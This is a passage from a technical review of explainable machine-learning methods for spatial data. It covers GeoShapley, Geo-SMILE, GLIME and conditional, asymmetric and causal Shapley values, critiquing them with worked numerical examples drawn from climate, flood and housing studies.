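where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the values and the weights $w_{ij}$ pick out the neighbours. The measure is positive where a place and its neighbours are all above average or all below it. It is negative where a place stands out, such as a cool park in a hot city.

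Chen generated five smooth patterns on a grid of 10,000 points, including gradients and a radial pattern, and trained XGBoost to predict the value at each point from latitude and longitude alone. Chen calls the sum of the two coordinates' SHAP values SHAP_Geo. Its absolute value correlated with local Moran's I at above 0.94 for every pattern. For seven variables from 20,640 Californian census areas, the correlation ranged from 0.64 for population to 0.88 for house prices.

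The synthetic result is a weak test because the two measures are almost the same quantity. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. When the coordinates are the only inputs, their combined value must equal that difference, however the method divides it between them. If the model fits well, the difference is close to $d_i$, the place's value minus the average value. In a smooth pattern, neighbours have nearly the same value as the place itself, so local Moran's I is roughly proportional to $d_i^2$. The study therefore in effect correlates the absolute value of $d_i$ with its square. For an even gradient from one side of a map to the other, this correlation can be calculated without any machine learning. It is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or about 0.968, which matches Chen's figure for the horizontal pattern.

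Any attribution method whose credits add up to the same total would have scored equally well. The critics object to how the method divides credit among inputs that depend on one another, such as latitude and temperature, and a model whose only inputs are coordinates can't test that objection. The Californian data are more informative because real neighbours often differ, but the agreement there is weaker.

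### Choosing a method by its measured properties

Careful users also have to choose among methods that disagree. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) trained two networks to identify the decade of an annual temperature map, using maps from 40 climate simulations covering 1920 to 2080. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and LRP gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised feature of climate change. A scientist who used only one of these methods could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the cooling contributed to the network's prediction.

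Bommer and colleagues scored each method on the same five properties that Klotz and colleagues examined for satellite images: robustness, faithfulness, randomisation, complexity and localisation. They rescaled every score so that an explanation made of random numbers gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On the simpler, fully connected network:

- All the methods were robust, with scores between 0.85 and 0.93.
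- Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the version of LRP that keeps negative contributions were the most faithful, with scores up to about 0.6. Sensitivity methods such as the gradient did worse, and on one metric they fell below zero.
- Sensitivity methods responded best when the network's weights were randomised, as an explanation that depends on the network should.
- No method did well at placing its credit in the North Atlantic, perhaps because the network relied on other regions too.

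They advise deciding which properties matter for the task, measuring them and then choosing a method. For this task they would use LRP, and they suggest adding a sensitivity method to show other aspects of the decision.

The faithfulness ranking depends partly on how the test works. The test replaces some cells with a fixed value and checks whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. In a linear model, setting a group of cells to zero changes the output by exactly the sum of their Input×Gradient attributions, so Input×Gradient gets a perfect score. The gradient scores lower because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each cell, not how much each cell contributes to it. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge this.

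The test also creates unrealistic maps. The temperatures had been rescaled so that zero is each cell's long-term mean, so setting a few cells to zero in a map from the 2070s would place them among much warmer neighbours. Higgs and colleagues argue that such tests should alter physically connected groups of variables together. They also question robustness as a goal, because near a tipping point a small change in the input should change the explanation.

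Deep SHAP was less faithful on the second network, which was convolutional. Bommer and colleagues attribute this partly to the method's weakness with correlated features. Their study was meant to help scientists use the generic methods well, but this result gives the critics some support.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues on philosophical grounds that an explanation can be useful without being fully faithful to the model. A completely accurate account of a complex network would be as hard to understand as the network itself, so every usable explanation simplifies. Scientists already learn from simplified models, and Oh argues that they can also learn from simplified explanations if they state where the simplification holds. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". The paper also argues that understanding comes from a cycle in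 which researchers use an explanation to form a hypothesis, ask experts whether it makes sense and test it against new evidence.

His main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes. Heat maps from explanation methods highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The measurements support that finding whether or not the heat maps were faithful.

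The guess about the high latitudes in the temperature study is also testable, because 80 simulations of the same year show directly how much Arctic temperatures vary by chance.

The argument is weaker as a defence of generic methods specifically. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. He replies that methods designed for a specific task do better, which is close to what the critics want. He also concedes that he relies on a single case study and gives no measurable criterion for when an explanation is bounded tightly enough.

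### A good baseline and an impossible mixture

Choosing a realistic baseline settles what the explanation compares, but a Shapley calculation still mixes the baseline with the present state. Suppose two models predict heat stress in cattle from air temperature and dew point. The baseline is a real spring day and the prediction is for a real summer day. The models agree on every state that can occur:

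| State | Air temperature | Dew point | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline day | 8 °C | 4 °C | 10 | 10 |
| Hot, dry day | 30 °C | 4 °C | 24 | 24 |
| Today | 30 °C | 20 °C | 30 | 30 |
| Impossible mixture | 8 °C | 20 °C | 14 | 34 |

Both explanations divide a rise of 20 between temperature and dew point. For model A, the Shapley values are 15 for temperature and 5 for dew point. For model B, they are 5 and 15. The ranking reverses because of the models' predictions for a state that no cow will ever experience and no training data could cover. Checking that the Shapley values add up to 20 would not reveal the problem, since they do in both cases.

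One precaution is to remove correlated inputs before training. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of South Asian monsoon storms in which the researchers dropped variables until no pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This makes impossible combinations of inputs less likely, but the remaining variables may then get credit for the influence of the dropped ones.

Agreement between methods is only limited evidence that they are reliable. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps in the temperature study, which Mamalakis and colleagues attribute to a simple network and a nearly linear task. In an *additive* model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so impossible mixtures do no harm and the two methods must agree if they share a baseline. Higgs and colleagues point out that only additive models guarantee this agreement. The matching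 maps are therefore little evidence that the methods would be reliable for a model in which variables interact strongly, as they do in the cattle example.

Some methods agree because they are nearly the same calculation. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, Higgs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between Input×Gradient and two versions of LRP, which reduce to something very similar to Input×Gradient on that type of network. All three assign little or no relevance to inputs near zero, even when those inputs matter to the prediction. Suppose a network recognises a late decade partly because one patch of ocean has stayed at its long-term mean while everything around it has warmed. That patch has a value of zero on rescaled maps, so neither Input×Gradient nor a version of LRP that works the same way assigns it any relevance.

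## The proposal to give location its own place in the explanation

The simplest remedy changes how the explanation treats location, without changing the trained model. The Shapley calculation treats latitude and longitude as a single input, called location, rather than crediting each separately. Li built this idea into GeoShapley, and other researchers have since proposed different ways to measure how much a prediction depends on location.

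### Location as a single player

GeoShapley gives the model either a site's true coordinates or both coordinates from the background data, so no query can combine Lisbon's longitude with Helsinki's latitude. The credit for location also stays the same if the coordinate axes are rotated. This approach still works when a modeller describes location with dozens of derived columns, such as distances to fixed points, that mean little individually.

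GeoShapley also separates what location does alone from what it does in combination with other inputs. It splits a prediction into four kinds of term:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \phi_0 + \phi_{\text{GEO}} + \sum_j \phi_j + \sum_j \phi_{(\text{GEO},j)}$$

- $\phi_0$ is the base value, the average prediction over the background data.
- $\phi_{\text{GEO}}$ is the intrinsic location effect, which comes from being at this place.
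- $\phi_j$ is the effect that another input, such as rainfall, has regardless of place.
- $\phi_{(\text{GEO},j)}$ is the additional effect of that input at this particular place.

Li estimates these terms by extending Kernel SHAP, which turns the Shapley calculation into a regression. The procedure runs the model on every combination of known and unknown inputs, taking the unknown values from the background data. It then looks for credits such that, in each combination, the credits of the known inputs add up to the model's output. Usually no set of credits fits every combination, so the regression minimises the squared errors. With $m$ inputs, a combination in which $s$ are known gets the weight

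$$w(s) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{s}\, s\,(m-s)}.$$

Combinations with very few or nearly all inputs get the most weight because they best isolate each input's contribution. The weight is infinite when no input or every input is known, which forces the credits to add up exactly to the prediction.

Li's extension adds a credit for each pairing of location with another input, and this credit counts only when both are known. Treating the two coordinates as one input also halves the number of combinations, from 1,024 to 512 for a model with eight other inputs, although the procedure must run each combination against every background site.

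### A worked example

Suppose a crop model has two inputs, a single coordinate $u$ for the distance north and the rainfall $r$. It predicts $f = u + r + ur$. Today $u = 1$ and $r = 2$, and the baseline for both is zero.

| Known inputs | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Location only | 1 |
| Rainfall only | 2 |
| Both | 5 |

Location adds 1 when rainfall is unknown and 3 when it is known, so its ordinary Shapley value is 2. Rainfall adds 2 when location is unknown and 4 when it is known, so its value is 3. Each value includes half of the product term $ur$, but nobody could tell that from the two values alone. GeoShapley's regression has four outputs to match and four terms to set, so it fits exactly. It gives a base value of 0 and assigns 1 to location, 2 to rainfall and 2 to their interaction.

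Li's paper also gives a general formula for each term, but these formulas produce different values from the regression. In this example they give 2 for location, 3 for rainfall and 1 for the interaction, which add up to 6, although the prediction is 5. The first two numbers are the ordinary Shapley values, which together already include the whole interaction, so the third number counts part of it again. Li's estimation procedure is the regression, whose terms add up correctly.

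Despite its name, the intrinsic location effect depends on the baseline rainfall. If the baseline is 1 instead of 0, the base value becomes 1, the location effect 2, the rainfall effect 1 and the interaction 1. The location effect doubles, although the model and the site are the same. This happens because the term measures the effect of location at baseline rainfall, and in this model location matters more where more rain falls.

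The regression has another weakness, which appears when two ordinary inputs interact. It has terms for interactions with location but none for interactions between other inputs, so it has to put those somewhere else. Take a flood model that multiplies rainfall by soil moisture and ignores location. Set both inputs to 1 against a baseline of zero, so that the prediction is 1. Ordinary Shapley values give each input a half and location nothing. Solving the regression as Li sets it out gives these credits:

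| Term | Credit |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1/3 |
| Soil moisture | 1/3 |
| Rainfall with location | 1/3 |
| Soil moisture with location | 1/3 |
| Location | −1/3 |

Li states that the location terms are zero when the model contains no spatial effects. This is true if the other inputs act additively, but it can fail if they interact. A hydrologist could easily meet such an interaction, since rain falling on wet ground is a standard cause of floods.

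### Coefficients that vary across the map

Geographers often want a coefficient, such as the extra yield per millimetre of rain at each place. GeoShapley supplies one by adding an input's two terms and dividing by the input's distance from its mean:

$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{\phi_j + \phi_{(\text{GEO},j)}}{x_j - \bar{x}_j}$$

In the crop example, this is (2 + 2)/(2 − 0) = 2. The model can be written as $u + (1+u)r$, so the true coefficient of rainfall at $u = 1$ is also 2. This ratio corresponds to MGWR's local coefficients, and the intrinsic location effect corresponds to its local intercept.

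Where an input is close to its mean, the division turns a small error in the numerator into a large error in the coefficient. In *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, Li and Peng (2025) instead obtained coefficients by smoothing the interaction values across neighbouring places.

A related method, SA-SHAP, published by Mohammad Vahidnia in 2026, gives the credit for each interaction with location to the other input. In the crop example, rainfall would get 4 and location 1. Mohammadi and Aslansefat report that SA-SHAP matched MGWR's coefficients for ride-hailing demand in Chicago. A single credit per input is easier to map, but the reader can no longer tell whether rain helps everywhere or only at that location.

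### Tests against known answers

Li tested GeoShapley on a simulated 50-by-50 grid. The outcome combined a pure location effect, two inputs whose coefficients varied across the grid, one input with a constant slope of 2 and one with a U-shaped effect. When Li applied GeoShapley directly to the equation that generated the data, it recovered every part. He then added random noise, which limited the share of variance a model could explain ($R^2$) to 0.975. He fitted seven kinds of model and compared the effects they had learned.

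| Model | $R^2$ | Effects recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.757 | constant slopes only |
| Random forest | 0.906 | some of the structure, with much noise |
| MGWR | 0.943 (on the data used to fit it) | varying and constant slopes, but not the U-shape |
| XGBoost | 0.964 | the spatial trends and the other effects |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian process, neural network | 0.969–0.971 | nearly everything |

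Other experiments gave similar results for accurate models. Li and Peng simulated data on a grid and on the 3,109 counties of the contiguous United States. They compared plain coordinates with *Moran eigenvectors*, a set of up to 200 map patterns calculated from which places are neighbours. Plain coordinates gave the more accurate models, and GeoShapley recovered both coefficient maps from the best of these models. Coordinates did badly when neighbouring places tended to differ, as they can when plants or firms compete for space. Li and Peng add that coordinates cannot represent links that do not follow distance, such as migration from New York to Florida. Climate teleconnections are also links of this kind.

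Deng, Li and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Computational Efficiency and Explainability of GeoAggregator*, applied GeoShapley to a transformer neural network that predicts the value at each point from the data around it. GeoShapley recovered the two coefficient maps with less noise from the transformer than from XGBoost. On a laptop, computing the explanation took about 1,800 seconds for the transformer and 100 for XGBoost.

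*An ensemble framework for explainable geospatial machine learning models* (Liu, 2024) reports worse results. On a 30-by-30 grid where every effect was linear, GeoShapley's coefficients for a neural network were noisy, and they resembled MGWR's only after Liu smoothed them with geographically weighted regression. In a harder test with squared and cubed inputs, GeoShapley missed one of the four coefficient maps entirely. However, the models it explained generalized poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.97 on the training data and 0.5 on new data. The missed map was for the squared input, which was as often negative as positive. The best straight line through a symmetrical U-shape is flat, so no coefficient could have described that effect. Liu's plot of the effect as a curve showed that GeoShapley had captured it.

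All four simulations drew the inputs at random, independently of one another and of location, so none of them tests the critics' complaint about dependent inputs. Because any input value could occur anywhere on the grid in Li's simulation, GeoShapley never queried an impossible state. His equation also contained no interaction between two ordinary inputs, so it could not expose the leak in the flood example.

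### Location as a substitute for missing causes

Li's example with real data is house prices around Seattle. He trained XGBoost on 16,581 sales, using eight features of each house, such as living area and construction grade, plus its coordinates. Location was the strongest factor. It lowered the price by up to 43% or raised it by up to 123% from a base of about $430,000. A house in Bellevue would therefore cost three to four times as much as an identical one in the rural south.

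Li attributes this effect to employers, public transport, zoning rules and school districts, none of which the model had as an input. The location term combines the effects of everything that varies by location and is missing from the inputs. Adding school quality as an input could shrink the term, even though Bellevue would be no less desirable.

Two case studies from Spain show how large that change can be. In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) predicted annual air temperature from 195 weather stations and fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) from 124 monitoring stations. For each variable, they fitted a sparse model with one predictor (elevation for temperature, main-road density for pollution) and a full model with many more, such as satellite measurements and land cover. They then added coordinates and measured their share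 of importance with random forests' built-in measure instead of Shapley values.

| Model | $R^2$ without coordinates | $R^2$ with coordinates | Coordinates' share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, sparse | 0.51 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Temperature, full | 0.92 | 0.93 | 19% |
| Pollution, sparse | 0.02 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Pollution, full | 0.30 | 0.31 | 23% |

In the temperature models, coordinates made up for most of the missing predictors, and their importance fell from 50% to 19% once those predictors were available. In the sparse pollution model, coordinates accounted for 79% of the importance but had almost no ability to predict. A high importance score for location can therefore mean that geography matters, that the modeller left something out, or that the model has overfitted to the station locations.

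Uncertainty intervals help with only part of this problem. Li refitted the Seattle model on resampled sales and greyed out every location effect whose 95% interval included zero. Mohammadi and Aslansefat mention a newer method, GeoXCP, which Lou and colleagues published in 2026. It adds intervals to attributions using *conformal prediction*, which sets an interval's width from errors on held-back data. Either kind of interval can show that an attribution is unstable, but a stable location effect may still stand in for an unmeasured cause.

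### The cost of using coordinates as inputs

GeoShapley can attribute an effect to location only if the model's inputs include some description of location. A landslide model that uses slope, rock type and rainfall but no coordinates will get a location effect of zero, even if those inputs vary strongly across the map. The only exception is a leak of the kind in the flood example. Getting a location effect therefore requires adding coordinates, which can make the model worse.

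Milà and colleagues tested the effect of adding location predictors to 12,800 random forests on simulated maps. They trained each forest on 200 points in one area, then used it to predict the rest of that area and a separate one. Adding coordinates or other descriptions of location never improved predictions in the separate area. A decision tree splits its data at thresholds such as "east of 200". If every training site lies west of 250 and the new area starts at 260, the tree groups each new site with the easternmost training sites, however far away it is. Milà and colleagues advise modellers to rely on causal predictors when predicting for new areas.

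Within the sampled area, coordinates helped when the sample covered the area evenly and the ordinary predictors left a strong spatial pattern unexplained. They usually did harm when the sample was clustered, which is common in environmental monitoring because stations tend to be near towns and roads.

The usual accuracy test can hide this harm. It holds back a random tenth or fifth of the sites, many of which have a close neighbour in the training data. For the sparse pollution model with coordinates, $R^2$ was 0.37 under the random test but 0.04 (see the table above) under a test that reproduced the distances between stations and the places to be predicted. A modeller who relied on the random test would keep the coordinates and then explain a location effect that is useless for prediction.

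### Geographic neighbourhoods

GLIME brings geography into the explanation without adding a location term. LIME gives more weight to altered copies whose values are close to the original's, so its "local" neighbourhood is defined by similarity in variables such as temperature or income, not by distance on the map. In *Predicting households’ residential mobility trajectories with geographically localized interpretable model-agnostic explanation (GLIME)*, Jin, Park and colleagues (2023) replaced that neighbourhood with a geographic unit, such as a state.

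In one study, researchers trained a neural network on data from 1.1 million US households to predict whether each would stay put, move within its county, move to another county or move to another state. They then altered groups of inputs and measured the effect separately in each state. A household's history of moving mattered most in every state, while neighbourhood and state variables had unusually large effects in North Carolina and Delaware.

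States are meaningful units for tax or housing policy, but floods and soils do not follow state borders, so an environmental scientist would need to choose river basins or climate zones instead. The explanations would depend on that choice, and two fields on either side of a boundary could get different ones. The household study is also limited by its model. The network classified 82% of cases correctly, but 79% of the cases were households that did not move, and it identified only 11% of the moves within a county.

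Liu's framework, XGeoML, applies the same idea to the model itself. It trains a separate model for each place on nearby data, then explains each model with LIME, SHAP or a tree-based importance score. The models do not need coordinates as inputs because distance determines which training data each one uses and how those data are weighted. In Liu's harder test, XGeoML's importance scores captured the map for the squared input that GeoShapley had missed. Importance scores have no sign, so they suit a U-shaped effect but do not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

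XGeoML applies weights by multiplying each site's inputs and outcome by the square root of its weight. In a linear regression, this is equivalent to counting distant sites less, but it distorts the data when the relation is curved. For example, a site with $x = 2$, $y = x^2 = 4$ and a weight of one quarter becomes $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, which is no longer on the curve. This may be why Liu got better predictions by giving every site within a certain distance the same weight (an $R^2$ of 0.75) than by letting the weights decline with distance (0.66).

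### Geo-SMILE and the relocation of places

Geo-SMILE, which Mohammadi and Aslansefat introduced in November 2026, tests how a model depends on location by moving places around the map. It produces two separate explanations. The Feature branch keeps every place where it is and replaces some of the other inputs with their medians. The Geo branch leaves those inputs unchanged and moves some places to the centres of other, randomly chosen places.

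Each branch tries 4,000 combinations of changes and records the model's average prediction over all the sites. It weights each combination by how little the change disturbed the data, using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far values must shift to turn one distribution into another. With $D$ as the sum of these distances over the altered columns and $\sigma$ as the median of $D$, the weight is

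$$w = e^{-(D/\sigma)^2}.$$

A linear model fitted to the weighted results gives one coefficient for each input or place. Mohammadi and Aslansefat call the coefficient for a place its GeoSensitivity. A positive value means the average prediction is higher when the place stays where it is than when it moves.

The distance $D$ compares the list of eastings before and after the change, and does the same for the northings, so it does not measure how far each place moves. If two equally sized districts swap positions, even across the whole city, both lists keep the same values and $D$ is zero apart from the small random noise that the method adds to the coordinates.

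Mohammadi and Aslansefat tested Geo-SMILE on XGBoost models of crime in Hull, house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing in Chicago. They measured its fidelity by how well the linear model predicted the results of combinations it was not fitted to, with 1 as a perfect score.

| City | Places moved in the Geo branch | Feature branch | Geo branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 168 small census areas | 0.910 | 0.906 |
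| Seattle | 100 groups of house sales | 0.989 | 0.842 |
| Chicago | 160 groups of census tracts | 0.940 | 0.844 |

They interpret the lower Geo scores in Seattle and Chicago as a sign that a linear model approximates relocation less well. The set-up suggests another cause. XGBoost predicts each site from that site's inputs alone, so moving one district does not affect the prediction for any other. If $\delta_g$ is the average change when place $g$ moves to a random destination, the expected result of moving a set $S$ of places is

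$$y_0 + \sum_{g \in S} \delta_g,$$

where $y_0$ is the average prediction when none of them moves. This is exactly linear. Scores below 1 must therefore come from chance, mainly the random choice of destinations, which the method averages over only ten draws. The Geo scores cannot show whether a linear explanation suits the model, because this design guarantees that it does. It would be simpler to move each place to every possible destination and average the changes directly.

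The Hull results could also be compared with the opinion of a local expert, who had marked areas covering 58 of the 168 census areas as informative about crime. These included 16 of the 20 places with the largest GeoSensitivity, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Agreement over the full ranking was much weaker, at 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison tests plausibility against one person's opinion. Coordinates did not improve the model's accuracy in Hull, where $R^2$ was 0.895 with or without them, so the GeoSensitivity map shows how the model used an input it did not need.

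### Places that cannot move

Mohammadi and Aslansefat acknowledge that a relocated site may combine coordinates and attributes that rarely occur together. How much this matters depends on the subject. It makes sense to ask what a three-bedroom house would sell for in another part of Seattle, because such a house could stand there, but a weather station 2,000 metres up in the Pyrenees could not keep its elevation if it were moved to the beach at Valencia.

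GeoShapley has the same problem because it combines coordinates from the background data with the site's known elevation, soil and climate. Conditional Shapley values are designed to avoid such mismatches. For the transformer, Deng and colleagues deliberately kept each point's true neighbours when GeoShapley changed its coordinates. The model therefore has information from those neighbours even when location is supposed to be unknown, so the location term leaves that information out.

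Most of the published tests use house prices, crime, ride-hailing or household moves, where many attributes can plausibly occur in many places. There are fewer environmental applications. Mohammadi and Aslansefat cite one, a 2025 study by Ke and colleagues that used GeoShapley to examine urban flooding. A site's location fixes its elevation and its distance from a river, so separating their effects from that of location is much harder than separating the effects of a house's features from those of its neighbourhood.

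Mohammadi and Aslansefat suggest limiting relocations to destinations that suit a site's attributes. The Pyrenean station could then move only to other high ground. This would avoid placing a station with an elevation of 2,000 metres on a beach, but the explanation would describe only how the prediction varies among mountain sites.

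## The proposal to explain with realistic states and physical groups

One remedy is to leave the trained model alone and change how the explanation varies the inputs, for example by keeping a mountain station on high ground. Some researchers fill in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. Others vary physically related inputs together, or replace them with combined variables. Each approach needs either a statistical description of the data or a scientist's knowledge of the process.

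### Two neighbouring cells

A map with two neighbouring cells shows how conditional Shapley values differ from marginal ones. The cells' temperatures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model uses only the first cell, so $f = x_1$, and today both temperatures are 2.

| Known cells | Marginal output | Conditional output |
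|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Cell 2 only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when cell 2 is known and cell 1 is missing. The marginal version draws cell 1 from all days, over which its average is 0. The conditional version accounts for the warm neighbour. For normal variables on this scale, the expected value of one cell is the correlation times the value of the other, which here is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

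Writing $v_2$ for the output when only cell 2 is known, and averaging over the two orders in which the cells can be revealed, gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2 - 0) + (2 - v_2)\big], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_2 - 0) + (2 - 2)\big].$$

With $v_2 = 0$, the marginal values are 2 and 0. With $v_2 = 1.8$, the conditional values are 1.1 and 0.9. Both pairs add up to 2, but almost half of the conditional total goes to a cell that the model doesn't use.

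If 100 cells on a larger map always had identical values and the model used only one of them, each would get a conditional value of 0.02. The credit each cell gets therefore depends on how many redundant inputs the researcher includes. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor an explanation ranks as important. Conditional values can violate this principle, because splitting one variable's credit between two columns may drop both below another variable.

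### Estimating what the known inputs imply

The two-cell calculation is easy because the distribution is known. With real data, the researcher has to estimate how the missing inputs behave for every subset of known ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP to do this. Their simplest version assumes that all the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, for which the average of the missing inputs $m$ given the known inputs $k$ is

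$$\boldsymbol\mu_{m|k} = \boldsymbol\mu_m + \Sigma_{mk}\,\Sigma_{kk}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}_k - \boldsymbol\mu_k).$$

The formula starts from the missing inputs' averages, $\boldsymbol\mu_m$, and shifts them according to how far the known inputs are from their own averages. The matrices $\Sigma$ hold the variances and covariances from the training data. A second version keeps each input's observed distribution and assumes normality only for the links between inputs. A third takes missing values from training examples that resemble the present case, giving closer matches more weight. Close matches become scarce as the number of known inputs grows, so a combined method uses them when three or fewer inputs are known and the normal formula otherwise.

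In a simulation with ten skewed, dependent inputs, Aas and colleagues measured the average error of each method's Shapley values:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree models | 1.181 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar training examples | 0.307 |
| Similar examples, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

The comparison used conditional Shapley values as the "true" values, so it measures how well each method estimates them. It does not test whether they are the right values to estimate.

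None of this requires a hydrologist or meteorologist, but the choice of distribution is still an assumption about nature. A normal distribution fitted to daily rainfall can produce negative rain, and one fitted to temperature and dew point can put the dew point above the temperature. Higgs and colleagues say that data in Earth science rarely constrain such assumptions well. A conditional method with a poor distribution can test the model on impossible states, just as the marginal method does.

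Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, replaced the formulas with neural networks. One of their methods trains a *generative model*, a network that produces new examples resembling the data, to fill in the missing inputs. The other trains a surrogate network $g$ to predict the original model's output from partial inputs, by minimising the average of

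$$\big(f(\mathbf{x}) - g(\mathbf{x}_S)\big)^2$$

over many examples and many subsets $S$. The best possible $g$ is the average output given the known inputs, which is exactly what the Shapley formula needs. The surrogate was more accurate on all four data sets they tried and needed about a tenth as many model runs. However, each new model needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve every model trained on the same data.

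They also built a test with a known answer. Each of 10,000 synthetic cases had 20 readings of the same hidden quantity, and in 1% of cases the first five readings contradicted the rest, as if five thermometers in a cluster had failed. A detector found every faulty case, so a correct explanation should have given those five readings the most credit. Marginal explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases at very low noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal calculation combined readings from different cases, which created contradictions for the detector to flag.

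### True to the model or true to the data

The main objection to conditional values is that they give credit to cell 2 even when the model ignores it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right way to drop an input and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by conditioning are flawed. In their view, the explanation should be of the algorithm, and changing one of its inputs does not change the others. A model that ignores cell 2 will give the same forecast if the sensor there breaks.

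Frye and colleagues reply that an input should get credit for the information it carries, regardless of how the model's formula uses it. Suppose one crop model uses NDVI directly, while another calculates it from the red and near-infrared bands. Both make the same prediction for every real pixel. Marginal values give NDVI all the credit in the first model and none in the second, while conditional values are identical for both. The same holds for the two cattle models described earlier, whose predictions differed only for weather that cannot occur.

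Their experiment on US census data shows why this might matter. They trained a network to predict income, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal value for sex fell to zero, but its conditional values remained similar to the original's because other inputs still carried much of the same information as sex.

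Conditional values have a drawback for anyone who plans to use a model in new conditions. Two flood models may agree on all past weather but diverge in a warmer climate, and conditional values cannot reveal the difference in advance. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases outside the data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". Their first experiment used a linear model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, reset the highest-ranked ones to their averages, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked by marginal values. This is almost guaranteed for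 a linear model, because an input's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is reset.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how well explanations identify the genes behind a drug response. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that drops most inputs and tends to keep only one from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

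Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, and using marginal values. This worked about as well as using conditional values with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Choosing a different model can therefore provide some of the benefit of a conditional explanation.

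For environmental work, this suggests using marginal values to check whether a flood model depends on an unreliable gauge, because conditional values could assign importance to a gauge the model ignores. Conditional values are suitable for finding which parts of the ocean carry information about next season's rain, although they do not show which parts cause it.

### A known order of causes

Many environmental processes have a causal direction that correlation doesn't capture. For example, rain upstream raises the river downstream, and not the reverse. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that uses this knowledge by giving more weight to some orders of revealing the inputs. In its usual form, the method always reveals a known cause before its effects, so the cause gets credit for whatever it implies about them.

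*Causal* Shapley values, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed, keep every order but change how missing inputs are filled in. The output for a set $S$ of known inputs becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid do(\mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S)\big],$$

where *do* means that someone sets the inputs to those values instead of merely observing them. Observing a high river makes recent rain upstream more likely. Raising the river by closing a gate downstream does not.

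Heskes and colleagues worked out a two-input example under four causal structures. Applied to the two cells above, their results give these credits, with cell 1 first:

| Why the cells are correlated | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 influences cell 1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 1.8 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Cell 1 influences cell 2 | 1.1, 0.9 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Something else influences both | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 | 2, 0 |
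| Each influences the other | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 |

If the cells are river gauges and cell 2 is upstream, the first row applies. The asymmetric version assigns 1.8 to the upstream gauge, which is the part of today's downstream level that was already predictable from the upstream level, and assigns only 0.2 to the gauge that the model uses as input.

The third row covers neighbouring patches of sea, which often warm together because the same weather system covers both. Causal Shapley values respect the direction of causes, but in this case they give the same answer as the marginal version and use the same impossible inputs. Setting one patch by intervention gives no information about the other, so the method may pair a very warm patch with a very cold neighbour.

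For the causal version, a domain expert has to supply a partial order, which sorts the variables into groups and puts the groups in causal order. The expert also has to judge whether the variables in each group are correlated because of a shared outside cause or because they influence one another. The software package *shapr* (2025) takes both as settings. Asymmetric values need only the order, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that even one known cause can be used by placing it first.

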